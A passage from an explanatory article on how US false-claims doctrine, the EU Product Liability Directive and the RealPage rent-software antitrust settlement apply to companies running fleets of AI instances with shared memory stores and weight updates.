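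That objection is weaker for a fleet with a memory store. If the email reader had saved Hallam's complaint, the instance that wrote the statement could have found it with one search. A court might then decide that the company was reckless not to require that search, and under the US law on false claims, recklessness counts as knowledge. Keeping the complaint out of the store might not protect the company, because deliberate ignorance also counts as knowledge. A company that isolates its instances for security should therefore give complaints another route to whoever signs its statements. Both cases concerned human employees, and it is unclear how far their reasoning extends to AI instances.

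### Software that keeps learning

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product caused harm, regardless of what anyone knew or whether anyone was at fault. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

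It wouldn't help Hallam or the purchasing company. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. A company's misdirected payment isn't covered.

Suppose a firm sells heating software in which several instances share a memory store. One instance wrongly notes that a family has moved out, another turns off the heating, and the pipes freeze and flood the house. The family would have to show that the system was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but wouldn't have to single out an instance. If the family makes a plausible case, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the firm refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is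 likely to be right.

Courts must consider the system's ability to keep learning after release when they judge whether it was defective. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or connected services that remain under their control. The manufacturer would therefore still be responsible for a fault introduced by last night's update to the weights. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the family can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

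This gives the manufacturer a strong reason to keep the records described earlier. A firm that can't identify which weights or which note led to the decision will struggle to rebut a presumption or recover part of the cost from the supplier of a faulty component.

### Separate companies, one algorithm

Competition law can apply to several companies together when they make decisions through the same software. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and helped them align their rents. The landlords didn't have to talk to one another, because each supplied data to RealPage and received recommendations based partly on the others' data.

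The settlement that the department filed for court approval in November 2025 contains no admission of wrongdoing. Its terms restrict two routes by which one landlord's data can affect another's rents:

- **While the software is running,** it may not use competitors' confidential data to set a rent.
- **In training,** RealPage may use confidential data only if it is at least 12 months old, and may not use data from active leases.

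The models can't calculate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned prices between competing users, stop collecting confidential information through market surveys, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

The two routes correspond to a memory store and a fine-tuning update. Suppose a vendor runs purchasing fleets for several competing manufacturers. If all the fleets could read one store of current prices and bids, each manufacturer's instances would be acting on its rivals' confidential information. Giving each manufacturer its own store would prevent this, but the information could still reach every fleet if the vendor trained one set of weights on all the manufacturers' recent orders. The settlement binds only RealPage, so it doesn't set a 12-month rule for purchasing software, but it gives such a vendor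 a reason to keep separate records of which clients' data each fleet can read and which clients' data went into its weights.
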